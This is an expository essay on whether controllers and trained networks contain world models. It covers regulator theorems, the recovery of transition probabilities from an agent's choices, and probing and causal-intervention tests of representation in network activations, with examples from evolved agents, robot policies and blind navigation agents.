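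Suppose a heater raises the temperature of a room by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat reads "cold" at 19 °C or below, "warm" at 21 °C or above and "fine" at 20 °C. It switches on at "cold", switches off at "warm", and otherwise stays as it is. If success means staying between 19 and 21 °C, these four pairs form a regulating set:

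| Thermostat now | Room now | Room next | Reading | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 °C | 20 °C | fine | on |
| on | 20 °C | 21 °C | warm | off |
| off | 21 °C | 20 °C | fine | off |
| off | 20 °C | 19 °C | cold | on |

To find the agent's beliefs in a state $x$, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in $K$:

$$B(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in K\,\}$$

When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. These are beliefs about what is possible, without probabilities. $B$ is a consistent belief map if the beliefs change as a reasoner's would:

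$$\{\,y' : \text{some } y \in B(x) \text{ leads to } y' \text{ and } o \text{ under } a(x)\,\} \subseteq B(x')$$

A reasoner who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 °C and that the heater is on can infer that the room will next be at 20 or 21 °C. If the next reading is "fine", the room must be at 20 °C. The thermostat stays on, and the belief that goes with "on" is "19 or 20 °C", which is less precise but still true. The symbol $\subseteq$ allows the agent to forget in this way, but not to rule out something that might be true.

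The theorem holds because $B$ is the regulating set written in another way. The beliefs update consistently if and only if no pair in $K$ leads out of $K$, and the agent always believes its goal is satisfied if and only if $K$ lies within $G$. This makes the proof short and very general, but calling the agent a believer adds nothing to what we already know about its workings from the regulating set.

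Virgo and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the result with a doorstop. It has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the environment is somewhere in $K$ and will still be there at the next step. The model of the environment can be arbitrarily complicated, but nothing in the doorstop varies with it. They call such a model trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. A detective who searches for clues and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, since the beliefs attributed to the detective would change with the evidence. Most systems of interest lie between the two, and Virgo and colleagues don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is.

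The beliefs also depend on the observer, who chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set explains its success. If success for the thermostat means staying between 18 and 22 °C, the largest regulating set gives it the belief "18 to 21 °C" when it is on, even though nothing in the thermostat has changed. However, the observer can't attribute just any belief, because the dynamics have to support the interpretation. A thermostat with its wires crossed, which heats the room when it is warm, has no regulating set for either range. Under Shea's task functions, history rather than the observer would determine what counts as success.

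### Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

The thermostat has one goal, but an agent that can pursue many goals has to be sensitive to much more of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use this to prove a result about what can be inferred from such an agent's choices. They consider environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving to each possible next state, called transition probabilities, depend only on the present state and the agent's action, and don't change over time. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see the state in full.

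The agent receives a goal along with the history so far, and the two determine its next action. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. The agent's policy, meaning its whole pattern of choices, then determines an estimate of each transition probability. If the true probability is $p$, the estimate is wrong by at most

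$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a sticky button opens a door with probability 0.7, and the agent must press it ten times. It can choose between two goals, "the door opens at most $r$ times" and "it opens more than $r$ times", and its first move reveals its choice. At $r = 6$, the first goal has a 35 per cent chance and the second 65 per cent, so the best agent chooses the second. At $r = 7$, the first has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent switches to it. Someone who knew nothing about the button could infer from this switch that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More trials narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the bound depends on $\delta$.

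For a true probability of 0.7 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the bound is 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. The bound is much less informative for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the bound at depth 100 is 0.015, so the estimate could be zero and the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem that shows why the depth matters. It concerns myopic agents, which pursue only outcomes that must come about immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy can't be used to derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities, because the agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the outcome, but not how likely the outcome is.

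They also tested the method on agents that violate the main assumption. The environment had 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated transition probabilities, and the agents learned from records of random actions in it. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. But the average error of the recovered probabilities was low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny compared with those of real tasks.

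Uneven competence seems to be the normal case. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the goal and the present state alone, then no $\delta$ below 1 holds for goals of every depth. They therefore examine transitions one at a time. If the agent does well on a set of goals that depend only on one transition, the error for that transition is at most

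$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

With the figures used above, this bound is 0.03 at depth 100, about half the earlier one. The second term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so by depth 1,000 the earlier bound is smaller. The algorithm that certifies a transition also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't certify what an agent has learned about an unknown one.

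Both papers base their results on the agent's behaviour, not its activations. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They describe it as less ambiguous than Conant and Ashby's theorem, which seems fair, because a constant policy can satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem but would fail the bets on the sticky button.

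### Interpreted, extracted or used

Virgo and colleagues' theorem supports at most the claim that a good controller behaves as if it had a model, and even the doorstop does that. Conant and Ashby's theorem supports even less, because it shows only that there is an optimal regulator whose actions are a function of the disturbance.

The claim that a model can be extracted from a controller is stronger. Richens and colleagues justify it for agents that are competent across enough goals, and Lu and colleagues for single transitions. The recovered probabilities describe the real environment, and they would be wrong if the agent's choices were badly suited to it. But they may not exist anywhere in the agent. The extraction procedure calculates them by offering the agent a series of bets and finding where its choices switch. Nielsen's formula similarly recovers an engine's speed from quantities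 that the valve doesn't respond to.

Wentworth's theorem and the internal model principle give the best support for the claim that a model is present and used. In both, the controller loses access to the source of its information but must keep acting well, so something inside it must carry that information and affect what it does. But these results justify only modest models, either a memory in an arbitrary code or a part that continues the disturbance.

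Theorems about behaviour can't settle whether a controller contains a model, because two controllers can behave identically and work differently. Suppose one heating controller calculates heating times from a formula for the room's temperature, while another looks them up in a list, prepared at the factory, that covers every combination of starting and target temperatures. The same model can be extracted from both. In the first controller, the number 0.05 represents how quickly the room loses heat. If we change it to 0.06, the controller will estimate that warming the room from 14 to 20 °C takes 80 minutes instead of 70, and its other estimates will change as they should for a draughtier room. Changing an entry in the second controller's list changes only that estimate.

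## Testing the criteria on a network's activations

In the heating controller with the formula, we know in advance that 0.05 stands for heat loss. The numbers in a trained network are unlabelled, so researchers have to find the state that carries a property before they can change it. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets out procedures for finding and changing such states. She starts from three conditions that many philosophers accept: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. She treats these as building blocks rather than a definition, so that supporters of different theories can run the same experiments.

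### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding divides a network in two at some layer. The lower layers turn an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the upper layers turn $h(s)$ into an output. A task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. We ask whether the vectors $h(s)$ represent a property $Z$, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

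To test for information, researchers train a probe on some of the vectors and measure its average loss $L$ on others. This loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once we know $h$, so it sets a lower limit on the mutual information:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \geq H(Z) - L$$

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the entropy of grammatical number, $H(Z)$, is 1 bit. A probe loss of 0.2 bits then means that the layer carries at least 0.8 bits of information about number. But the upper layers may not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't represent it.

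To test for use, researchers edit $h(s)$ so that it carries less information about $Z$ and check whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the upper layers read $Z$, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The edit must make every plausible, successful probe's prediction of $Z$ less certain, since the upper layers might otherwise still read it. It must also barely change the predictions of probes for other properties. In practice, researchers train several probes and treat them as a sample of all such probes.

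When an edit removes information from a network's activations, the output has to get worse in the specific way expected from losing that information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If an edit removes only the information about number, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model instead gives 99 per cent to "was" and 1 per cent to "were", the edit has changed the tense but not the number.

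To test for misrepresentation, researchers take an input on which the network failed, edit its activations to represent the true value, and check whether the output improves. In one of Harding's invented examples, a language model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If editing the activations towards "noun" makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, this supports the suspicion. If the edit makes no difference, the error probably has another cause.

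Researchers can also write in a false value. If they change the encoded number of "man" to plural, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". This edit shows that the state would cause an error if it were wrong. It works best alongside a successful correction, which is evidence that the state was wrong.

The researcher chooses the task in all these tests, so errors are judged by the researcher's standard. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises the objection that a state should be wrong by the system's own standard, not an interpreter's. A language model that calls a grammatical sentence ungrammatical may still be predicting the next word well. Shea would use the training history to identify the task, but language models often go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks that no stage rewarded.

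### Changing one property and not another

It is hard to remove one property from a network's activations and nothing else. A popular method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this on what is left until no linear probe can recover the property. A non-linear probe may still recover it. The method can also damage other properties whose directions overlap with the deleted ones.

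Suppose a vector has two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and is currently $(2, 1)$. A probe for number reads $h_1$, and a probe for sentence structure reads $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$, so both give a score of 2. Deleting the first coordinate leaves $(0, 1)$, which reduces the number score to zero and the structure score to 0.8. If the network then makes mistakes, we can't tell which change caused them. Changing the vector to $(0, 2.5)$ instead sets the number score to zero but keeps the structure score at 2. Harding suggests searching for such edits in small steps, with a penalty whenever a probe for another property changes its prediction.

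This protects only the properties that researchers have thought of, although probes are easy enough to train that the list can be long. If no edit can separate two properties, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the vectors represent. In a training set with no cows at night, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" would be such a pair.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

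Another way to change a state is to replace it with the state from a different input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that adds three digits. We suspect that the network first computes $x + y$ at some location and then adds $z$. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, copy the state at that location from the second run into the first, and let the network finish. If the location holds $x + y$, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it holds only $x$, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it holds the complete sum, the output is 15. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and so a million swaps to check.

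This is an interchange intervention, the operation that Sutter and colleagues used with their alignment maps to test for causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding wrote with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, states the requirement for a causal abstraction as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $\tau$ translates its states into values of the algorithm's variables. $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. The equation has the same form as the one for a dynamic homomorphism, but it relates the network to an algorithm rather than to the world, so something else has to connect the algorithm's variables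 to the world.

Geiger, Harding and Icard get this connection from the inputs and outputs. Their example is the two-pairs task again, with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces instead of lists of numbers. They assume that the inputs already represent shapes and expressions and that the output already represents yes or no. On these assumptions, a variable represents whether the faces have the same expression if it depends on the two faces and combines with the result for the shapes. Whatever part of the network corresponds to that variable inherits its content.

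In a small hand-built network, this part is a pair of units. One computes the first face's value minus the second's, the other computes the reverse, and both replace negative results with zero. If both faces smile, the units are at $(0, 0)$. Manually setting them to $(1, 0)$ gives them the content "different expressions", which makes the output wrong as long as the network gets the shapes right.

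An error that arises naturally is harder to fit into this account. Suppose a network follows an algorithm perfectly except that it treats one pair of unequal faces as equal. A second algorithm, which adds an exception for that pair, describes the network exactly. If we always preferred the more exact algorithm, no state would ever misrepresent anything. This is a form of the disjunction problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that we may prefer the simpler algorithm because it predicts better, or because a larger system treats the network's answer as a mistake and tends to correct it.

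Predictions about new tasks also limit how general a content we can attribute to the state. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces, we can test them next with shapes and arrows. A child who uses the general algorithm should succeed again, provided they can tell up from down. If the child fails, the state represented at most a limited kind of sameness.

One advantage of swaps over edits based on probes is that they copy a whole state that the network produced in another run. But Harding points out that researchers who use a swap assume the network represents the donor input correctly. If it doesn't, they insert a false value without knowing it. It is also hard to find two inputs that differ in only one property, except among very simple sentences.

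### Conditions that don't require success

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman doesn't claim that all four are necessary. A map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but a traveller navigating with it does nothing related to ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

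Yetman requires robust behaviour where Shea requires success. A traveller who always holds the map with north pointing south will reliably get lost, but Yetman thinks this traveller obviously has a map. The two requirements give different experimental results. Removing the information from the map wouldn't make the traveller's navigation any worse, so the map would fail Harding's test for use if the task is to arrive. The map would pass if the test measured only whether behaviour changes in the way the map's content predicts. I think Yetman is right about the paper map, but people made that map to help travellers find their way, and an activation vector has no such independent purpose.

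*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, adapts its three conditions on representation from Harding and adds a standard for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations at each layer. The formula for heating times is behaviourally faithful to both heating controllers, but explanatorily faithful only to the one that computes with it. Because this standard compares values on ordinary inputs, it doesn't by itself show that a matching state has any effect.

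### From properties to relations

Most of these tests check one property at a time. Suppose a network has a state for each of fifty towns, and swapping the state for Paris with the state for Rome always changes its answers in the right way. This shows that each state has the right effects. But a network with a separate list of answers for each town would also pass this test, even if the distances between its states were random. Testing a structural claim requires an experiment that changes the distances, angles or order of the states.

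We can't change the distance between two states without changing at least one of them, and that change alone might alter the output. A useful control is to move all the states by the same amount in the same direction, which changes every state but preserves the distances between them. If the later layers respond to distance, moving one state should change the output, but moving them all together should not. For angles, the control is to rotate all the vectors together. For order, it is to stretch the gaps between states without changing their order.

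We could instead add "the distance between A and B" to the algorithm as a variable and look for a state that holds it. Finding one would be good evidence that the network computes the distance. But it would again be a single state with a single content, and we would still have to show that the network computes the distance from the spacing between the states for A and B.

### Five steps, with a railway

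The test proposed below combines Harding's interventions with Shea's requirements that later processing respond to a relation and that the match explain success. It is not an established protocol.

1. Name the things in the world, the relation among them, and the relation among activations that is supposed to match it, all before looking at the results.
2. Fit a map of limited complexity between the two. Check it on items left out of the fitting, and compare the result with an untrained network.
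3. Show that later layers respond to the relation, using edits that change it and controls that preserve it.
4. Distort the relation by degrees and measure how success declines.
5. Predict from the distorted map which particular errors the network will make, and look for them.

The following example and its results are invented. A network receives the names of three stations on a 100 km railway line and outputs whether the second or the third is nearer to the first. The line has 60 stations at uneven intervals. The network's early layers turn each name into a vector of 200 activations, and its later layers compare the three vectors.

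The relation to be represented is the distance between stations along the line, and its proposed counterpart is distance along one direction in activation space. The counterpart has to be the same relation for every pair of stations, so a map that showed some distances by spacing and others by colour would not meet this requirement.

A linear map from 200 activations to kilometres has 201 adjustable numbers, so it could fit 45 stations perfectly even if someone had shuffled their positions. The researchers therefore keep only the two directions in which the activation vectors vary most, which leaves three adjustable numbers. The map places the other 15 stations with an average error of 2 km. In an untrained network the error is 26 km, about the same as guessing the middle of the line every time, so the positions evidently can't be worked out from the station names alone.

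To test sensitivity, the researchers take a question that starts at 40 km and offers stations at 46 and 50 km. The network correctly chooses the station at 46 km, which is nearer. The researchers then move that station's state along the fitted direction by the equivalent of 8 km, to 54 km. On the internal map, the station is now 14 km from the start and the other is 10 km away, so the network should choose the other. If they instead move all three states by 8 km, to 48, 54 and 58 km, the distances remain 6 and 10 km, so the answer should not change. Over 400 such questions, moving one state changes 92 per cent of the answers, and moving all three changes 4 per cent. Moving one state equally far in a random direction changes 5 per cent.

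**Distorting the map.** The researchers shrink the eastern half of the internal map. A station at position $p$ beyond 50 km moves to $50 + c(p - 50)$, where $c$ is less than 1. They ask questions that start from the station at 50 km, with one candidate $x$ km to the west and another $y$ km to the east. The network should wrongly choose the eastern station whenever

$$cy < x < y$$

If all distances up to 50 km are equally likely on each side, this happens in a fraction $(1-c)/2$ of the questions. When both candidates are to the east, their distances shrink by the same factor, so the distortion should cause no errors.

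| Scale of eastern half ($c$) | Predicted errors, opposite sides | Observed errors, opposite sides | Observed errors, both east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 21% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 32% | 5% |

The errors rise roughly as predicted in one column and hardly at all in the other, whereas simply damaging the network would have raised errors on both kinds of question. Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* distinguishes two ways to make a map worse, and this edit can produce both. The map can show a relation that doesn't hold, such as Rome being north of Paris, or it can use one part to stand for several things, such as a single dot for Paris and Rome. At $c = 0$ the whole eastern half shrinks to one point, so the network could only guess between two eastern stations.

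At $c = 0.6$, the distorted map predicts 200 errors in 1,000 questions with candidates on opposite sides. The network makes 180 of these errors and only 30 on the other 800 questions. The undistorted map also has errors, such as placing a station at 61 km that is really at 70 km. When asked whether this station or one at 35 km is nearer to 50 km, the network wrongly picks the misplaced station, because the map puts it 11 km away and the other 15 km away. Moving the state for that station to 70 km removes the error, which applies Harding's correction to a relation.

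These results would be strong evidence that the network uses a map of the line, but they wouldn't completely settle what the map represents. If trains always ran at the same speed, journey times would match the spacing as well as distances do. What the map represents would then depend on the training, which in this example rewarded answers about distance.

### How the tests can mislead

A powerful probe may learn the task instead of reading a property that is already in the activations. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they assign the labels at random, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 92 per cent on random ones, its high score is little evidence that the property was already there. A weaker probe that scores 90 and 55 per cent gives much better evidence. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that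 researchers also often take a low score to show that a property is absent, but the probe may be too simple to find it. *DirectProbe* (2021) avoids relying on any one probe by studying the regions of activation space that inputs with different labels occupy, and the distances between those regions. This is closer to what a structural theory needs, but it doesn't show that the network uses those distances.

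Similarity scores can also be high when a network's states capture only a coarse grouping. Representational similarity analysis lists the distances between all pairs of internal states and the distances between the corresponding things in the world, and measures how well the two lists agree. Suppose three cities in one country lie at 0, 100 and 300 km along a road, and three in another lie at 1,100, 1,200 and 1,400 km. A network's states are 1 unit apart for any two cities in the same country and 5 units apart otherwise. The correlation between the lists is about 0.95, although the internal distances show only whether two cities are in the same country. Comparing cities within each country reveals the problem, because the internal distances there are all equal and so don't reflect any differences in road distance.

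Interventions can push activations outside the range in which the later layers normally work. If researchers moved a station at 95 km by another 30, its state would lie far beyond the end of the line, and they could learn little from a strange answer. Swapping whole states avoids this, but swapping only some coordinates can still create a combination that no input produces. Smaller edits help, as does using random edits of the same size as a baseline. An intervention may also show no effect when it should, because another part of the network compensates. Harding suggests measuring the effect at the next layer, before a back-up mechanism can hide it, as well as at the output.

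An edit can also work through a dormant pathway, a route by which activations could affect the output but normally don't. Suppose unit 1 has an activation of 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but later layers don't use it. Unit 2 is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. Unit 3 has the same activations as unit 1 and normally determines the verb. The network outputs a singular verb when $a_3 + 3a_2$ is positive.

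Suppose we take a sentence with a singular subject and replace its activation vector's component along a direction that points equally towards units 1 and 2 with the component from a plural sentence. The two units change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$. The score falls from 1 to −2 and the network switches to a plural verb, so this direction appears to represent number. But if we copy both units from the plural sentence, they become $(-1, 0)$, the score stays at 1 and the verb stays singular. The first edit worked only because it used the variation in unit 1, which has no effect on the score, to change unit 2, which affects the score but never normally varies. Researchers can catch this by splitting a direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that has no effect on them, and swapping each separately. The fitted direction on the railway would need the same check.

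### Checking the metrics on known systems

These pitfalls are a reason to try the tests on systems whose correct explanation is already known. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, including both static and changing systems, and both discrete and continuous ones. They then altered either the system or its explanation so that the two no longer matched. A good metric should accept the original pairing and reject the altered one.

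Of more than thirty metrics tested, including probing accuracy and representational similarity analysis, only causal metrics reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, and only if they also tested the parts that the explanation leaves out. In most explanations of networks, a few components matter and the rest don't. For the railway, one would have to edit activations outside the supposed map and show that the answers stay the same. If the answers change, the explanation has left out something that matters.

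Even perfect accuracy on interchange interventions doesn't guarantee a valid causal abstraction, because the usual measure checks only the final output, and the steps in between may still be wrong. Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error, which samples interventions and measures how much the two sides of the causal abstraction equation differ. It passed every test on all ten systems, in some cases with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

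The simulations give good support for testing by intervention, but they were easier to test than a trained network because the researchers had constructed the correspondence between parts and variables by hand. The new measure can reject a bad explanation of a network once someone has proposed it, but finding the right parts is a separate problem.

### Whether complete access answers Facchin

Facchin argues that nobody has observed a structural representation in a brain. His opponents explain thinking by mechanisms that contain such representations. He says that if they are right, the vehicles of these representations must be real components that researchers can observe and manipulate like any others. He considers the responses of single neurons, maps across groups of neurons, and activation spaces, and concludes that none of them meets Gładziejewski's conditions. His opponents would then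 have to give up either the representations or the claim that their explanations are mechanistic.

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, change any of them and repeat the experiment exactly, but this access doesn't guarantee understanding. Méloux and colleagues recall that Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor whose every state they could observe, but failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties. Better recordings also wouldn't fully answer Facchin's argument, because he thinks the patterns neuroscientists have found are not of the right kind.

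Access to a network's activations helps researchers test whether the structural match guides action. In the rat, the claim that later processing compares sequences of place cells is still a hypothesis. In a network, researchers can distort the spacing of the states and measure the result directly. They also know the training data and the task, which matters because a structural representation is a relation between a vehicle and its target, and researchers can see only the vehicle by looking inside the system.

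Testing a network's activations helps less with the requirement that parts of the vehicle correspond one to one with parts of the target. Facchin allows any material constituent to count as a part. The railway network has 60 patterns that the same kinds of unit can take on, one for each station, rather than a separate piece for each station. At most three of these patterns occur in any one question. The network therefore has a structural representation of the line if possible states count as parts, but not if only separate physical pieces do, however well it does on the five steps. More recordings wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what a vehicle is. Even if possible states do count, success with a network would show only that training can produce a structural representation. Finding out whether evolution and learning have produced one in a brain would still require evidence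 from brains.

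## Networks trained to act

The railway network produces an answer and stops, so its output never changes its next input. A network that steers a robot or plays a game is part of a control loop, like the governor. Such a network may need fewer internal representations, because it can often get information from new input instead of storing it. Some of these networks respond mainly to their current input, while others plan a route before taking it.

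### An agent that catches circles

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a simulated agent that moves left and right while objects fall towards it. Its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven rays fan out above the agent, and each gives a stronger signal the nearer the object it hits. The signals go to seven sensory units, then to five interneurons that are all connected to one another, and then to two motor units. The state $s_i$ of each unit follows

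$$\tau_i s_i' = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)) + I_i$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, $I_i$ is any signal from a ray, and $g_j$ and $\theta_j$ set how unit $j$ responds. The larger $\tau_i$ is, the more slowly the state changes, so a signal can still have effects after it ends. A genetic algorithm found the weights by making random changes to copies of a network and favouring the copies that performed best. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials used in its evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones.

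The agent centres any object and scans it from side to side before catching or avoiding it. Its choice depends mainly on the object's width. The circle is 30 units wide and the diamond about 42, and the agent avoids objects wider than about 33 units.

Beer explains this without any state for "circle". For each possible object position, he calculated the speed the agent would settle at if the object stayed there. In some regions the agent moves towards the object, and in others it moves away. These regions differ for circles and diamonds because a wider object crosses different rays. As an object falls, it passes through several regions. The agent's speed lags behind the calculated speed, and its own movement changes the object's position relative to the rays. Small differences in what the rays detect gradually become a large difference in where the agent ends up.

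When Beer held objects still 75 units away, the agent centred circles and avoided diamonds, but at 50 units it did the opposite. When he swapped the shapes in mid-fall, the agent's final response depended on the exact moment of the swap until very late in the fall, as if it repeatedly made and unmade its decision. Beer found no circle or corner detectors, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons stands in for width. He regards a missed circle as a loss of coordination, like a dropped ball in juggling, rather than a misrepresentation.

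The interneurons must still carry information about shape, because only they send signals to the motors and the agent treats the two shapes differently. Beer argues that carrying this information isn't enough to count as representing it. He adds that if disturbing a unit causes a particular mistake, this shows only that the unit has a role in the dynamics. Harding's tests require more specific evidence, such as an edit that makes the agent treat wide objects as narrow at every distance. The reversal at 50 units makes a state for width seem less likely but doesn't rule one out, since the network could combine width with distance.

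In a reply, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark imagines a child playing the same game who makes a wrong move and immediately knows it is wrong. Beer's agent has no such gap between judgement and action. Clark suspects that explaining agents with this gap will require inner states with content. The gap would also allow misrepresentation to be different from failing at the task.

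### Information that the sensors lack

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, used a harder version of Beer's task to argue that evolution does produce representations. They define representation as the information that internal states share with the environment beyond what the sensors already show. With $E$ for the environment, $M$ for the internal states and $S$ for the sensors, their measure is

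$$R = H(E:M \mid S) = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S,M)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the environment for someone who knows the sensor readings, and the second is the uncertainty that remains if they also know the internal states. Suppose a block is equally likely to be drifting left or right, and the present reading fits both directions. If a hidden unit has stored an earlier reading that shows which direction is correct, $R$ is 1 bit. For a digital camera, $R$ is zero because its sensor fully determines the image it stores.

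The agent had to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. The blocks fell diagonally for 20 steps, and the agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so it had to compare readings from different times. There were 80 starting conditions. Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of network, each with 16 nodes, in 200 runs of 10,000 generations. The two kinds were artificial neural networks whose connections could also evolve and "Markov brains", in which logic gates link nodes that are on or off.

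Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 runs, while the best neural networks made 77 of the 80 decisions correctly. Average $R$ rose during evolution in both kinds, but rose more in the Markov brains. Across the 200 runs, the correlation between final $R$ and performance was 0.55 for Markov brains and a statistically insignificant −0.10 for neural networks. In both kinds, the internal states shared more information with the environment two steps earlier than with the present environment, as one would expect of a memory.

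The difference between the two kinds may be partly due to how $R$ was measured. To calculate it, Marstaller and colleagues reduced each hidden activation in the neural networks to one of two values. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their argument strictly applies only when activations are divided very finely, and reducing a state to two values can only remove information about the environment.

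$R$ can also be high for the wrong state. Suppose a block is on the left or the right, a hidden unit sends the agent left or right at random, and a sensor shows whether the agent is under the block. The hidden unit alone carries no information about where the block is, but together with the sensor it determines the block's position. $R$ is therefore 1 bit, even though the unit only records the agent's own move.

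Even without these problems, a correlation between $R$ and performance doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Marstaller and colleagues did force single nodes on or off to find which ones didn't affect performance. This tests whether a node matters causally, but not what it represents.

### Robots that reach for the wrong object

Recent work on robots shows that a network can contain information it makes little use of. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines four networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 combine vision, language and action, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn from predicting future images. All four succeed at least 98 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks. But robot training data often pair each scene with a single target, so a network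 could succeed by recognising the scene and making little use of the instruction.

To check this, the researchers left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. In simulation, π0.5 went for the new object in 13.0 per cent of trials and the other three models in 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. All four went for the old object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. On physical robots, π0.5 went for the new object in 10.8 per cent of trials and GR00T in 4.2 per cent.

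Linear probes nevertheless recovered the new target from the activations with high accuracy. The wording of the instruction also had some effect, since replacing it with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success on the original task from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. So the networks encode which object the instruction names and respond to language in some ways, but they rarely use the encoded target to choose an object. This is a little like Clark's child, though information that a probe can read is much less than a judgement. Studying behaviour alone could also mislead here. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may learn a model but plan badly with it, in which case a probe may find knowledge that their own method misses.

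Jiang and colleagues intervened on the instruction, but their evidence about the target's encoding comes from reading activations. A more direct test would be to strengthen the encoded target and see whether the arm changes course. *RoboIRS* (2026) already makes similar edits, steering the internal states of π0.5 while it runs, although towards states that predict success, not towards a chosen object.

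### A map in the memory of a blind agent

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that had no camera and so could not look at their surroundings at each step. They moved through simulated copies of real houses, sensing only their own position and heading. Each had to reach a point given by its coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. The network was an LSTM, a general-purpose design that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and has no built-in map layout. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens tendencies that lead to reward. The agents were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

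The agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time in unfamiliar houses. Their efficiency, which compares each path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9 per cent. For comparison, the researchers programmed an agent to head straight for the goal and follow any wall it hit, and told it each time whether left or right was better. It always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46 per cent. Without memory, the trained agents almost never succeeded. Their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

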